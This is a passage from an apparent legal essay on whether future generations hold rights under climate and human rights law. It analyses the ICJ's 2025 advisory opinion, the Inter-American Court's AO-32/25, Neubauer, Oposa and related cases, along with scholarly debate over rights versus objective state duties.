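The 2023 request was harder to answer in that way. The UN General Assembly asked in question (a) what obligations states have to protect the climate system from greenhouse gases "for States and for present and future generations". It asked in question (b) what legal consequences states face when they have caused significant harm, with respect to other states and to "[p]eoples and individuals of the present and future generations". A full answer to the second part of (b) would have settled whether someone born in 2090 can be a victim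 to whom a polluting state owes a remedy.

The International Court of Justice gave its advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. According to UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025*, all the judges supported it, which has happened only five times in 29 advisory opinions, though they also wrote 12 separate opinions between them. In the full text, the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the judges saw no need to reformulate the questions. They said they would identify only existing obligations, because a court cannot "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down".

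The most important of those obligations for future generations is the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. The Court held that this duty covers the climate, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct harm across a border, such as a poisoned river. A state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent harm, though it does not have to succeed. The judges called this standard "stringent" for the climate. They considered the production of fossil fuels as well as their consumption, so a government that licenses a coal mine could not escape the duty just by exporting the coal.

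### Trusteeship and "due regard"

The Court discussed future generations in paragraphs 155 to 157. Governments had given different accounts of intergenerational equity, but the Court called the principle's relevance to climate obligations "undisputable". It cited the 1992 climate convention and the preamble to the 2015 Paris Agreement, and repeated its earlier reference to "generations unborn".

In paragraph 156, the Court explains the principle by describing the living as "trustees of humanity", who must preserve "dignified living conditions" and pass them on. This is close to Brown Weiss's planetary trust. Thirty years earlier, Judge Weeramantry had urged the Court to act as trustee of the rights of future generations. The whole Court adopted the language of trusteeship but not the reference to rights. That omission matters because the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue the trustee,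 and the judges did not suggest that future generations, or anyone acting for them, could do the same.

The phrase "dignified living conditions" also suggests a minimum below which no generation should fall. Like the threshold account of harm, this minimum avoids the non-identity problem but allows a policy that leaves later people much poorer, as long as they can live with dignity.

Lawyers distinguish three uses of equity, or fairness: overriding a legal rule (*contra legem*), going beyond the rules to fill a gap (*extra legem*), and guiding how judges read existing rules (*infra legem*). In paragraph 157, the Court allowed only the third use of the principle. Judges may choose, among several possible readings of a rule, the one closest to the requirements of justice.

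If a country emits 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and has promised to reach zero in 25 years, it will emit another 500 million tonnes if it cuts steadily, but 900 million if it changes nothing for 20 years and makes all its cuts in the last five. Under the Paris Agreement, each party's plan is expected to reflect its "highest possible ambition". If a government argued that this phrase concerns only the final date, a judge could use the principle of intergenerational equity to reject that reading, because delaying the cuts leaves a hotter planet to later generations. The judge could not use the principle to hold a country to the Agreement after it had left, or to order payments to the unborn that no rule provides for.

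The Court added that states need to take "[d]ue regard for the interests of future generations" into account when they plan, adopt and carry out measures to meet their obligations. This requires states to consider those interests, so officials who licensed a coal mine without asking how it would affect the climate after 2100 would have failed to meet the requirement. If they had asked and licensed the mine despite an alarming answer, they would have met it, although they might still have breached the stringent duty to prevent harm.

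The judges accepted intergenerational equity as a guide to interpreting other rules, but they excluded the "polluter pays" principle from the applicable law because none of the climate treaties contains it. Since intergenerational equity is only a guide, a state can't breach it independently of those other rules.

### Who may claim

The Court dealt with the second half of question (b) in a single paragraph (para. 111). It found that whether individuals can hold a state responsible for climate harm depends on the specific treaties and other instruments that create rights between that state and those individuals. The general law of state responsibility does not give them a claim.

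This answer is conventional and applies to a farmer alive today as much as to someone born in 2090, but it does not resolve the part of the question about the unborn. The judges quoted the General Assembly's words about present and future generations once and then wrote only of "individuals". A lawyer asking whether a human rights treaty can protect someone before birth therefore has to look to the bodies that apply those treaties.

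States are in a stronger position. The Court found that they owe the international community as a whole a customary duty to prevent climate harm, so a state can demand an end to a breach without showing special injury to itself. Vanuatu, for example, could object to another country's emissions on this basis, and people born in Vanuatu in 2090 would benefit if it succeeded. But the claim would belong to Vanuatu, and a later government could drop it.

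### Missed opportunity or proper restraint

Julia Sebutinde, the Court's Vice-President, voted for the opinion but criticised it for leaving part of the request unanswered. Peter Lawrence, a climate law expert at the University of Tasmania, quotes her conclusion that states owe their climate obligations "not only to present generations but also to future generations". If states owe an obligation to future generations, those generations are rights-holders, so she went further than any of her colleagues did in the joint text.

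Sebutinde drew on the Maastricht Principles and the 2024 Declaration on Future Generations. The Declaration only weakly supports her argument, because its negotiators removed "obligations to future generations" from the draft. Lawrence agrees with her conclusion but notes that she did not explain why a duty to prevent harm to other states should also extend to later generations. African Law Matters' *Future African Generations and Intergenerational Climate Justice* reports Sebutinde's view that the Court did not fully address intergenerational justice.

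Lawrence himself warns that "due regard" could become a box-ticking exercise. A ministry could add a paragraph on future generations to every decision without changing any of them. He also regrets that the Court passed over an argument by Vanuatu, which had led the campaign for the opinion. Vanuatu described human rights as "living", meaning that judges must interpret them with regard to the future, and concluded that states must respect the rights of future generations and consider the best interests of children not yet born. The Court recognised a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment but did not explain how it relates to those children. Lawrence and Reder (2025), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Proxy Representation*, had argued that the judges should interpret intergenerational equity so as to protect future generations' human rights.

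Other readers are more pleased with the opinion. In the University of Amsterdam's *Future Generations Have ‘Interests’*, Simon Waswa argues that it makes those interests justiciable, meaning that judges can rule on whether a government has respected them. This seems right, though limited. National judges often review whether officials considered what the law required them to consider, and they could now ask for evidence that a ministry had looked beyond the next few decades. Lawrence also reports that Jochen Rauber observes that the due-regard requirement need not be confined to the climate. If so, the officials who approved the waste site would have had to apply it too.

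The best defence of the Court is that it refused to anticipate new law. Governments had cut the rights of future generations from their Declaration only ten months earlier, so if the judges had announced that those rights already existed, they would have struggled to identify states that accepted them. A bolder opinion would probably not have been unanimous, and unanimity makes the opinion harder for governments to dismiss. Lawrence suggests that the judges may also have wanted to avoid seeming to favour developed countries over developing ones.

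Defenders can add that the opinion protects later generations anyway, because strong emissions cuts now will benefit them. Lawrence accepts this but thinks it gives an incomplete account of what states owe. He is right that cuts now may not be enough to protect later generations, since a government may meet this decade's targets in ways that leave the hardest cuts to the next.

The Court had good reason not to declare a right, but its silence is harder to justify because the General Assembly had explicitly asked about individuals of future generations. The judges could have said that the law on this point was unsettled, as the Human Rights Committee did in 1982 when it left open whether anyone could complain on behalf of future generations about toxic waste in Ontario.

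### The Inter-American right to a healthy climate

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in Costa Rica, published a bolder opinion three weeks before the one from The Hague. Chile and Colombia requested Advisory Opinion 32/25 in January 2023, and the court adopted it on 29 May 2025 and notified it on 3 July, according to the court's *After the Most Participative Process in Its History* (2025). The judges rephrased the two countries' questions to cover human rights in the climate emergency generally. The new wording does not mention future generations, but Chile and Colombia had asked about them, and the judges discussed them at length.

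The opinion recognises a human right to a healthy climate, meaning a climate system free of human interference that endangers people and nature. The judges derived it from the right to a healthy environment, which they had already found in the American Convention on Human Rights. The new right has an individual side and a collective side. A state violates the individual side when its failure to protect the climate also directly violates the rights of particular people, for example when a flood it should have helped prevent destroys a family's home. The collective side protects an interest that present and future generations share.

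Whether future generations hold this right depends mainly on paragraph 302, where the Inter-American Court of Human Rights wrote that the collective side of the right belongs to "the groups composed of those who share in this collective interest". Future generations share that interest, so they could be counted among the holders. However, this reading would also make other species holders of a human right, because the Court includes them in the same paragraph among those who share the interest.

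Elsewhere the judges were more cautious. In paragraph 307 they noted "an emerging tendency to recognize future generations as possessors of rights", which suggests that they had not already recognised such a right five paragraphs earlier. The only authority they cited for this tendency was Principle 7 of the Maastricht Principles, which protects today's children as they grow up. They did not cite Principle 2, which declares the entitlement of future generations. Another footnote quotes a German ruling that future generations do not yet have fundamental rights.

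The judges voted on each formal conclusion separately. By five votes to two, they concluded that the right to a healthy climate "protects present and future humanity in its collective dimension". By four votes to three, they described nature and its components as "subjects of rights". The majority was therefore willing to name a new and controversial rights-holder, but it did not call future generations "subjects of rights".

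At most, the Inter-American Court's advisory opinion supports a right that belongs to humanity as a continuing group, whose later members will benefit from it. It does not name the unborn as holders of the right, or give a particular person who will be born in 2090 a right of her own today. I-CONnect's *Symposium on the Inter-American Court Advisory Opinions Regarding the Climate Emergency* follows the text closely when it describes a right of every person that protects both present and future generations. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Advisory Opinion AO-32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025) describes the opinion more enthusiastically, as part of a leap toward justice between generations.

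### Humanity as a community that endures

The judges explained in paragraphs 308 to 313 why they protect future generations. They wrote that the ethical and legal foundations of human rights extend beyond people now alive to humanity as "a legal and moral community that endures over time". They compared this with the "common heritage" of humanity, a status that treaties give to the deep seabed and the Moon. They reasoned that generations form an unbroken continuum as new members join, so states must both secure rights for the living and pass them on to those who follow.

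Humanity is a better candidate for a group right than a single generation because, like a people, it persists when its members change. A policy that exhausts the Earth's resources could therefore leave humanity worse off in 2200, whoever is alive then, so the non-identity problem does not arise. Such a right still has the usual drawback of group rights, because a government could treat a benefit to humanity overall as offsetting the poisoning of one valley.

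The court drew more definite duties from this idea of community than those set out in The Hague. Each generation must leave a stable environment that allows later generations "similar opportunities for development". This standard is more demanding than dignified living conditions, since people can live in dignity and still have far fewer opportunities than their grandparents had. States must also share the burdens of climate change fairly. They fail to do so if they postpone action without justification and leave the damage and cost to future generations, or if they make vulnerable people today pay for the move to clean energy.

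Under these principles, a state's target for cutting emissions must be binding and as ambitious as possible, with deadlines, and it must reflect the country's past emissions and what it can afford. The judges treated limiting warming to 1.5°C as a minimum starting point. A government that gave "due regard" to the future and then chose a weak target would satisfy paragraph 157 of the other opinion, but not this opinion.

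The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' opinion is also advisory, but the court asks every member of the Organization of American States to consider it, according to the official summary, *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025). The court calls on states to promote ways of integrating future generations' interests into climate action. Lawrence, citing Nolan, points out that the court left unclear whether anyone could bring a case before it on behalf of future generations.

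### The peremptory ban on irreversible damage

In the Inter-American opinion, the judges found by four votes to three that international law contains a peremptory ban on human conduct that could irreversibly harm the balance of the ecosystem on which life depends. This is the most ambitious part of the opinion, and it does not depend on whether future generations hold rights. No state may depart from a peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, even by treaty. The standard examples are the bans on genocide and slavery.

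The majority's argument in paragraphs 287 to 294 runs roughly as follows:

1. Peremptory norms already protect some fundamental human rights.
2. Nobody can enjoy those rights on a planet that can no longer sustain life.
3. Judges must interpret rights so that they are effective. If states cannot meet a recognised obligation without first meeting another, the law must recognise the other one too.
4. Therefore, the ban on destroying the conditions for life is itself peremptory.

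The second step is plainly true, and the third is a reasonable way to interpret a treaty. The conclusion is less secure, because something can be necessary for a peremptory norm without being peremptory itself. For instance, people need food to enjoy the right to life, but this does not make every rule that protects farmland peremptory.

A further difficulty is that, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a norm is peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts it as one. The majority cited treaties, General Assembly resolutions and rulings by regional courts, but described them as an "emerging juridical recognition" of the ban. By using "emerging", as the Maastricht Commentary does for its principle, the majority conceded that states have not yet fully accepted the ban. Three weeks later, the International Court of Justice reached its own conclusions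 on the climate by applying the ordinary duty to prevent harm.

If the ban exists, it is an objective duty. A state would breach it by causing the damage, regardless of who was alive to suffer from it. The ban would therefore cover some cases of human extinction that individual rights do not. A war that wrecked the biosphere would breach it, but an engineered disease that killed only humans might not, because the ecosystem would survive.

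The ban would not cover most ordinary cases. The judges' examples of forbidden conduct include large-scale radioactive pollution and the destruction of forests that regulate the climate, with lasting effects on whole ecosystems. A single leaking waste site or coal mine is probably too small to qualify, although the judges did not say how states should assess many small contributions to the same irreversible harm.

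### KlimaSeniorinnen and the limit to people now alive

The European Court of Human Rights was the first of the three courts to rule, and the only one to issue a binding judgment. On 9 April 2024 it decided a case against Switzerland brought by KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women who argued that worsening heatwaves endangered their health. The court found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life under the European Convention on Human Rights, mainly because it had not set adequate limits on its emissions.

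In paragraph 420 of KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland (2024), the European Court of Human Rights said that states' legal obligations under the Convention extend to people who are now alive and within their jurisdiction. This follows naturally from Article 1 of the Convention, which requires states to secure rights to everyone within their jurisdiction. The judges did not strictly need the point to decide a case about women in their seventies, but it is the clearest statement by an international court against the view that the unborn already hold human rights.

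In the same paragraph, the judges gave future generations a considerable role in their reasoning. As Lawrence notes, they observed that later generations face increasingly severe effects of climate change but have "no possibility of participating" in today's decisions. This makes governments more likely to put short-term interests first. The judges treated that risk as a reason for courts to review climate policy, and it helped persuade them to relax their rules on standing so that an association could sue. Critics who would leave elected parliaments to balance the interests of different generations have to address this argument, since parliaments answer only to people who can vote now.

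The judges also considered future generations when deciding what Switzerland had to do. They held that states must act immediately and set intermediate targets on the way to net zero, so as not to place a disproportionate burden on future generations. The Inter-American judges quoted this part of the ruling and agreed with it. Suppose a country that emits 40 million tonnes a year can emit only 500 million more in total if it is to do its fair share. At its present rate, it will use up this carbon budget in twelve and a half years, and everyone living there afterwards will have to manage without any emissions. If it cuts emissions steadily to zero, the same budget will last 25 years.

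The resulting duty is owed to the living but also protects people not yet born, whose interests help determine what it requires. This works well for climate policy in the next few decades because a late and sudden cut in emissions would burden today's children as well as people born later, so a living claimant can complain of that burden.

This approach works less well for harm that begins after everyone now alive has died. In its own opinion, the International Court of Justice quoted a finding by the UN's climate scientists that many changes to the climate will be irreversible for centuries or millennia. If a policy protected everyone alive today but committed coastal towns to flooding in 2250, nobody to whom the Convention applies would be worse off. Similarly, under paragraph 420, officials who bury waste that will leak in 300 years owe nothing under the Convention to the people who will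 then live in the valley, however certain the harm.

### The Torres Strait Islanders and the right to pass on a culture

In 2022, two years before the Swiss case, the UN Human Rights Committee protected later generations in a different way, through the rights of living people. In *Billy v. Australia*, Indigenous people from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait, between Australia and Papua New Guinea, complained that rising seas were flooding villages and family graves, and that Australia had violated their rights by doing too little. The Committee agreed in part. According to *Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance*, it held that Australia had failed to take adequate measures to protect the islanders' traditional way of life.

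Part of this failure concerned the right of minorities to enjoy their own culture. The Committee reasoned that Australia had endangered the islanders' ability to maintain their way of life and to pass on their traditions and their use of the land and sea to their children and future generations. The islanders hold that right today, but a culture is already damaged if its members cannot hand it down. A state may therefore have to protect conditions decades ahead to respect this right for people living now.

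The Inter-American Court has long reasoned in the same way about Indigenous land, which it says communities must be able to pass on to future generations. Lawrence is disappointed that the International Court of Justice did not read intergenerational equity as requiring states to preserve Indigenous heritage. Such a duty would have fitted the judges' cautious approach, because it depends on peoples who already exist.

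This approach is hard to extend to everyone. Human rights law recognises an Indigenous people's tie to its land, but a family that happens to live in the valley above the waste has no comparable right to pass on clean groundwater. If the family moves away before the leak, it loses even its weak connection to the people who are eventually harmed.

The Committee was also strict about future harm. The islanders argued that their right to life was threatened because their homes could become uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. The majority found no violation of that right, partly because Australia still had time to protect or relocate them. If 10 years is too long for living, identifiable people, a complaint about deaths in 2180 will face an even harder test. But the reasoning depends on the state still being able to prevent the harm later, which leaves room for complaints about emissions or waste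 with irreversible effects.

The Committee's decisions do not bind states as court judgments do, though the treaty obligations they interpret are binding. *Billy* settles little about the status of the unborn. Nolan complains that the Committee moved back and forth between living children and future generations, and this complaint applies to the very passages a lawyer for the unborn would want to quote.

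### The African Court's pending opinion

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights has not yet given the advisory opinion on states' climate obligations that the Pan African Lawyers Union requested. In September 2025 the Court invited outside observations. NANHRI (2026), a network of 47 national human rights institutions, made a submission. A coalition that includes youth and conservation groups from several African countries also made one, in the Center for Human Rights and Environment's *Amicus Curiae* (2026). Lawrence, writing after the International Court of Justice's opinion, reported that the African Court was due to give its own within months.

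According to Lawrence, the lawyers' request lists future generations as a vulnerable group, which gives the judges a reason to discuss them separately from children. The judges could follow the International Court of Justice and treat future generations' interests as a guide to existing duties, or follow the Inter-American Court and protect humanity as a continuing community. They also have a more direct option in Article 24 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which gives all peoples a right to a satisfactory environment. A people that exists today can hold that right on behalf of members not yet born.

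## National courts: a state duty without a right of the unborn

National judges dealt with claims for the unborn decades before international courts did. Their judgments don't bind other countries, but a lawyer can use them as evidence of international law. Judgments from many countries can help prove a general principle of law, and they can also help establish custom because they are a form of state practice.

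National judgments offer only limited support for a rule of custom or a general principle. A judge in Manila or Karlsruhe usually applies the national constitution because it binds her, whatever she thinks international law requires, so her judgment is weak evidence of custom. Judgments support a general principle only to the extent that they agree, and defeats count as much as victories. Koistinen's *Litigating for the future* surveys 80 climate lawsuits that invoke future generations and finds that many courts are still reluctant to engage with such claims, so the famous victories are not a fair sample.

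### The Philippine children who sued for the unborn

In 1990 a group of Filipino children, their parents and an environmental organisation sued the country's environment secretary over logging. They said they represented "their generation as well as generations yet unborn". According to their complaint, rainforest had covered about 16 million hectares 25 years earlier, but only 850,000 hectares of virgin forest remained, and the government had licensed companies to log 3.89 million hectares. They asked the court to cancel every timber licence in the country and forbid new ones. The trial judge dismissed the case because he thought the children had not identified a specific legal right, that logging was a political question and that cancelling the licences would impair contracts.

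The Supreme Court reversed that decision in July 1993. In *Oposa vs. Factoran*, Justice Davide (1993), writing for the Court, held that the people's constitutional right to "a balanced and healthful ecology" was enforceable, even though it appears among the constitution's statements of policy rather than in its Bill of Rights. He also found "no difficulty in ruling" that the children could sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for later generations.

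Davide based the children's power to sue for later generations on "intergenerational responsibility". He reasoned that each generation has a responsibility to the next to preserve nature, and that the children were fulfilling theirs by asserting their own right to a sound environment. This reasoning starts from an obligation of the living. It implies that people born later will have the same right, but not that they already have it.

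The passage may also be a dictum, a remark that the Court did not need for its decision and that later judges are free to ignore. The children were also suing for themselves, and the government had not disputed that the case was a class suit, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group. The case would therefore have gone ahead even if the Court had never mentioned the unborn. This argument seems right, although Davide called the claim for later generations a "special and novel element" and presented his answer as a ruling. Some Philippine judges have since treated it as one. An opinion in a 2014 case, which Lawyerly excerpts, describes "minors and generations yet unborn" as a category of party that *Oposa* established.

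The Court revived the lawsuit and allowed the children to add the licence holders as defendants, but it did not cancel any licences. Because it was ruling on a motion to dismiss, it assumed the facts in the complaint were true and never decided whether the logging was unlawful. The claimants apparently never took the case to a full trial, and the legal scholar D. B. Gatmaytan called it a "Pyrrhic victory" in the title of a 2003 article. Justice Florentino Feliciano, who agreed with the result, had warned that claimants should rely on "a specific, operable legal right" and not on a right as broad as the one to a healthful ecology.

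### Rights for the Colombian Amazon

Colombia's Supreme Court went further in 2018 by ruling for 25 children and young adults who had sued over deforestation in the Amazon. As Nolan reports, the judges found that deforestation was causing "imminent and serious harm" to the claimants and to everyone in the country, in present and future generations. They wrote of the environmental rights of future generations, which they based on solidarity within the human species and on the intrinsic value of nature.

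It is less clear whose rights these are. Nolan observes that the judges called the young claimants a future generation, but *Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance* cites the same judgment as an example of using the term only for people not yet born.

According to Koistinen, the judges in practice protected future generations mainly by recognising the Colombian Amazon itself as a subject of rights. Because the forest already exists, someone can sue on its behalf now without having to prove that a person born in 2090 has a claim. This also avoids the non-identity problem, because logging damages a forest that would have existed anyway. But a forest's rights protect later people only when their interests coincide with the forest's. Such rights would not help people in a valley with healthy trees but radioactive groundwater.

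The Court gave the government four months to prepare a plan against deforestation and five months to draw up an "intergenerational pact" for the Amazon with the claimants, scientists and local communities. A year after the judgment, Dejusticia, the Colombian organisation that had supported the claimants, reported that the government had failed to comply. Recognising more rights-holders does not solve that problem, because the government can ignore an order whether it rests on a right or a duty.

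### Suing for the unborn without proving that they have rights

Judges can let someone speak for future generations without deciding whether those generations hold rights. In *Mathur*, a case about Ontario's climate target, young claimants wanted to represent later generations as well as their own. According to Nolan, the Ontario court applied the ordinary Canadian test for public interest standing: whether the case raised a serious issue that a court could decide, whether the claimants had a genuine interest in it, and whether their lawsuit was a reasonable and effective way to bring it to court. None of these questions is about the rights of the unborn. The court found that the claimants met the test and let them speak for future generations too.

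The claimants had standing to represent future generations, but the court still had to decide whether the constitution protected those generations. The claimants argued that Ontario's target violated the guarantee of equality, which forbids discrimination on grounds that include age. The court decided that unequal treatment of future generations would be based on "generational cohort", which is not a listed ground.

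In the United States, many young claimants have relied on the public trust doctrine, under which public authorities hold certain goods, traditionally waterways, as trustees for the public. Koistinen notes that the doctrine focuses on the trustee's obligations, so claimants do not have to identify the beneficiaries exactly. Most of these claims have still failed. Judges have been unwilling to extend the doctrine to the atmosphere unless a legislature, the executive or a higher court does so first. An objective duty may be easier to define than a right of the unborn, but judges still need a basis for it in existing law.

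### Germany's carbon budget

Germany's climate law of 2019 required the country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 55% below 1990 levels by 2030. It set annual limits until then and left the government to set later ones by regulation. Children and adults in Germany, along with people in Bangladesh and Nepal, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the law was too weak. In the court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), which lawyers call *Neubauer* after one of the claimants, eight judges unanimously found part of the law unconstitutional.

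The judges ruled that the unborn do not yet have fundamental rights, either as individuals or as whole generations. But they found that two provisions of the constitution give the state duties for the sake of future generations. Article 2(2), which protects life and health, can require the state to protect people not yet born, but this duty is purely objective, meaning that the unborn hold no corresponding right. Article 20a obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly out of responsibility toward future generations. It gives nobody an individual right, because parliament considered and rejected a right to environmental protection in the constitutional reforms of 1994.

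Even so, the Federal Constitutional Court treated Article 20a as binding law that judges can apply. It reasoned that elections encourage politicians to focus on the short term, and that the future generations who will suffer most have no voice in today's politics. Article 20a would no longer restrain parliament if parliament alone could decide what the article means.

To work out what Article 20a required, the judges started from the Paris Agreement's limit of well below 2°C and preferably 1.5°C, which parliament had written into the climate law. To convert this limit into an amount of carbon dioxide, they used a calculation by the German Advisory Council on the Environment that the country could emit another 6.7 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) from 2020 onward. This was Germany's share of a global budget that gave a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C, based on the country's 1.1% of the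 world's population.

The climate law allowed emissions of about 7 gigatonnes of greenhouse gases by 2030. Carbon dioxide accounted for around 88% of Germany's emissions, so the law permitted a little over 6 gigatonnes of it. That would leave less than 1 gigatonne of the budget after 2030, barely enough for a year at the emission levels expected for 2031.

Despite these figures, the judges did not find that Germany had breached its objective duty under Article 20a. They considered the budget too uncertain to serve as an exact limit, and the law would nearly exhaust it without exceeding it. They also rejected the claim that the state had failed to protect the claimants' health, partly because it could still reduce the harm by adapting to a warmer climate, for example with better flood protection. The claimants living in Germany won because of their own future freedom:

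1. Almost everything people do still causes emissions, directly or indirectly, and the constitution protects their freedom to do it.
2. Article 20a does not allow the state to let warming continue indefinitely. As the carbon budget runs out, the state will have to restrict these activities more and more severely.
3. Carbon dioxide is almost impossible to remove from the atmosphere on a large scale, so every tonne emitted before 2030 leaves less for later.
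4. The claimants will live under the later restrictions, which the present law already helps to determine. The law therefore affects their freedom now.
5. Restrictions on freedom must be proportionate. One generation may not use up most of the budget while making few of the cuts, if this leaves the next with drastic ones.
6. The law lacked adequate rules for setting targets after 2030, which would have given people time to develop alternatives. It therefore violated the claimants' rights.

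The second step depends on the objective duty. If the state could lawfully ignore climate change, it would never have to restrict anyone's driving in 2035, and the claimants could not complain that the state was making such restrictions worse. The duty, which exists partly for the sake of the unborn, therefore helped the living claimants win.

The argument from freedom works only for people who will live under the restrictions. The claimants in Bangladesh and Nepal could not use it, because German limits on emissions will not apply to them. The judges also did not let two environmental associations sue as "advocates of nature", although the judges acknowledged that Article 20a would have more effect if people could enforce it directly. If Germany buried waste that would leak in 300 years, the state would have an objective duty to protect the people living near the site then. But the leak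 would not restrict the freedom of anyone alive today, and nobody could file a constitutional complaint on behalf of the people it would harm.

The judges gave parliament until the end of 2022 to correct the law. Parliament raised the target for 2030 to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045, according to Stiftung Forum Recht's *5 years since the climate resolution*. It amended the law again in 2024. The environmental organisation Germanwatch argues that this second amendment postpones cuts and allows more emissions than the constitution permits. Germanwatch has gone back to the Court with Greenpeace and 55,000 citizens, according to International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)*. At least one challenge to the 2024 amendment was still pending on 26 May 2026, when the law firm Baumann Rechtsanwälte (2026) filed further arguments.

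Claimants have had less success using this reasoning against companies. According to Mondaq, Germany's highest civil court ruled in March 2026 that individuals could not force car makers to stop selling combustion engines before the deadlines in European law. The claimants had argued that the manufacturers were using up too much of the remaining carbon budget.

### South Korea's missing targets

In August 2024, South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled on a similar gap. The country's climate law required a 40% cut in emissions from 2018 levels by 2030 and carbon neutrality by 2050, but set no targets for the years in between. The court upheld the 2030 target but found the law unconstitutional because it lacked these interim targets, and gave the legislature until 28 February 2026 to add them.

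Nolan quotes one of the complaints, in which the young claimants called themselves "the future generation" and claimed the same constitutional rights as everyone else. In the judges' view, the rights the state had violated belonged to living people.

The Korean judges reached this result more directly than the German ones. They found that the state had failed in its duty to protect the claimants' constitutional right to a healthy environment. The German claimants had lost on the state's duty to protect them and won only because climate policy would restrict their freedom later. A Korean claimant can complain about the warming itself, without showing that it will lead to such restrictions. This approach could also cover pollution unrelated to a carbon budget, though it too requires a living claimant.

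### The argument for giving up "rights"

National law is divided on whether the unborn hold rights. The German judges denied that they do, the Colombian judges accepted that they do, and Koistinen notes that Japan's constitution explicitly gives future generations "eternal and inviolate" rights. There is more agreement that the state must protect later generations in some way, so these judgments are better evidence for a general principle that imposes an objective duty than for one that gives the unborn rights.

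Pinto e Netto (2026), in *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations’ “Rights”*, argues that lawyers should stop claiming present rights for future generations. She considers the category too vague and unstable for a judge to identify the rights-holders, decide how far their rights extend and apply those rights. She also thinks such rights are neither necessary nor effective against climate change, because constitutions already contain objective duties that can protect future conditions, and that relying on rights of the unborn could distract people from what the state must do now. In an earlier Völkerrechtsblog article, *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations’ Rights* (2024), she observed that in the Swiss climate case the European Court of Human Rights had identified duties to share burdens fairly between generations without relying on rights of future generations.

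The objection about vagueness also applies to objective duties, which weakens it as an argument against rights. If judges cannot tell what future people are entitled to, they probably cannot tell what the state must preserve for them either. The German judges could apply Article 20a mainly because parliament had adopted a temperature limit, and a precise limit would make a right easier to apply too.

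Pinto e Netto's argument is stronger when future people's interests differ. In Verfassungsblog's *The Struggle Is Now* (2025), she asked whether all future people can meaningfully belong to a single, homogenous category. Someone born in 2040 may want the state to bury nuclear waste quickly, while someone born in 2400 would have preferred it to wait for a safer method. If both hold rights, a judge has to weigh their claims against each other. Under an objective duty, the legislature can set one safety standard for the site without giving each of them a separate claim.

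The cases also give some support to her claim that rights are unnecessary. Katalin Sulyok and Ole Pedersen's *Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance* argues that courts could not have reached some recent results without the idea of future generations. *Neubauer* is consistent with both views, since the judges relied on that idea while denying that future generations had rights. But it doesn't prove that an objective duty is enough by itself, because the judges found no breach of Article 20a and the claimants needed rights of their own to win.

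### What a right would add if someone else must sue

People who will be born in 2300 can't instruct a lawyer today, so someone else must bring the case, whether the unborn hold rights or only benefit from a duty. Suppose parliament lets any environmental association sue over the waste site. Under an objective duty, the association could ask a judge to stop the burial or make the state use a safer container. A guardian acting for unborn rights-holders could ask for the same orders. Getting these orders depends on who the law allows to sue, and parliament can decide that without giving the unborn any rights.

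Whether the unborn have rights does matter in a court that hears only people whose own rights are at stake. The German associations failed because theirs were not, and a guardian for unborn rights-holders might have succeeded. A state government or a quarter of the members of Germany's federal parliament can also ask the Constitutional Court to review a law without claiming that it violates their rights. But these are politicians, who face the same short-term pressures that Article 20a is meant to counteract.

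A right might also make judges stricter, though *Neubauer* suggests that this depends on what the state has done. The living claimants had a right to protection against climate change, but the Federal Constitutional Court asked only whether the state had done nothing, had chosen plainly unsuitable or completely inadequate measures, or had fallen significantly short of its goal. Unborn rights-holders would probably have faced the same lenient test. German judges are more demanding when the state itself interferes with a right. A right would therefore probably help the people of the valley more if the state buried the waste itself than if it failed to stop a private company from doing so.

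The people of the valley would also have a stronger claim to compensation, because the state would have wronged them personally.

Having a right could also harm the unborn. The judgment in a class suit normally binds everyone in the class, so Davide had to be satisfied that the Filipino children were "numerous and representative enough" to protect all the interests involved. If the children had gone to trial and lost, the government could have argued that people born in 2050 had already had their case heard, by representatives they never chose. An association that sues in its own name to enforce an objective duty doesn't create that risk, because losing would not give up anyone else's right.

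## Whether the claims of the unborn compete with those of the living

If a court ordered the state to build a safer vault for its waste, the money might come from a school or clinic that living people need. Supporters of future generations can reply that the living and the unborn mostly want the same things, such as clean water and a stable climate, and this is often true. But Stephen Humphreys, a law professor at the London School of Economics, argues that talk of future generations already harms some living people because it helps governments avoid their obligations to those people.

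### Humphreys's objection

In *Against future generations* (*European Journal of International Law*, 2022), Humphreys rejected the idea that responsibility for climate change is mainly something the present generation owes to later ones. He examined the idea's history and rhetorical effects, including its notions of sacrifice and legacy, and concluded that it "obfuscates". It blurs who owes what to whom because it treats each generation as a single party.

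A shareholder in a German coal company and a rice farmer in Bangladesh whose fields have turned salty as the sea rises both belong to the present generation. If politicians announce that this generation must make sacrifices for its descendants, the farmer seems to owe a debt, when it would be more accurate to say that people like the shareholder owe him one. A debt to the future is also easy to acknowledge, since nobody born in 2090 can collect it now. Humphreys accuses governments of turning away from "concrete urgent" responsibilities to living people by accepting nominal ones to an abstract future.

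The facts support his premise about who suffers. An *Introduction* on generational inequalities in climate change, in the Journal of the British Academy, quotes a 2025 finding that low-income regions bear "the brunt of the harm" from emissions concentrated among the world's wealthiest people. The German climate case also gives him some support, since the young Germans won while living claimants in Bangladesh and Nepal lost, even though they were more exposed to the warming itself.

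### The replies

Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla (2023), in *In Defence of Future Generations*, answered that Humphreys had described the discussion of future generations too narrowly, and they drew on Indigenous law, environmental judgments and legal practice to show its variety. They also argued that the idea has "emancipatory power" because it can help to reshape international law around solidarity "across time and space". On this view, concern for the farmer and concern for his great-grandchildren are part of the same solidarity.

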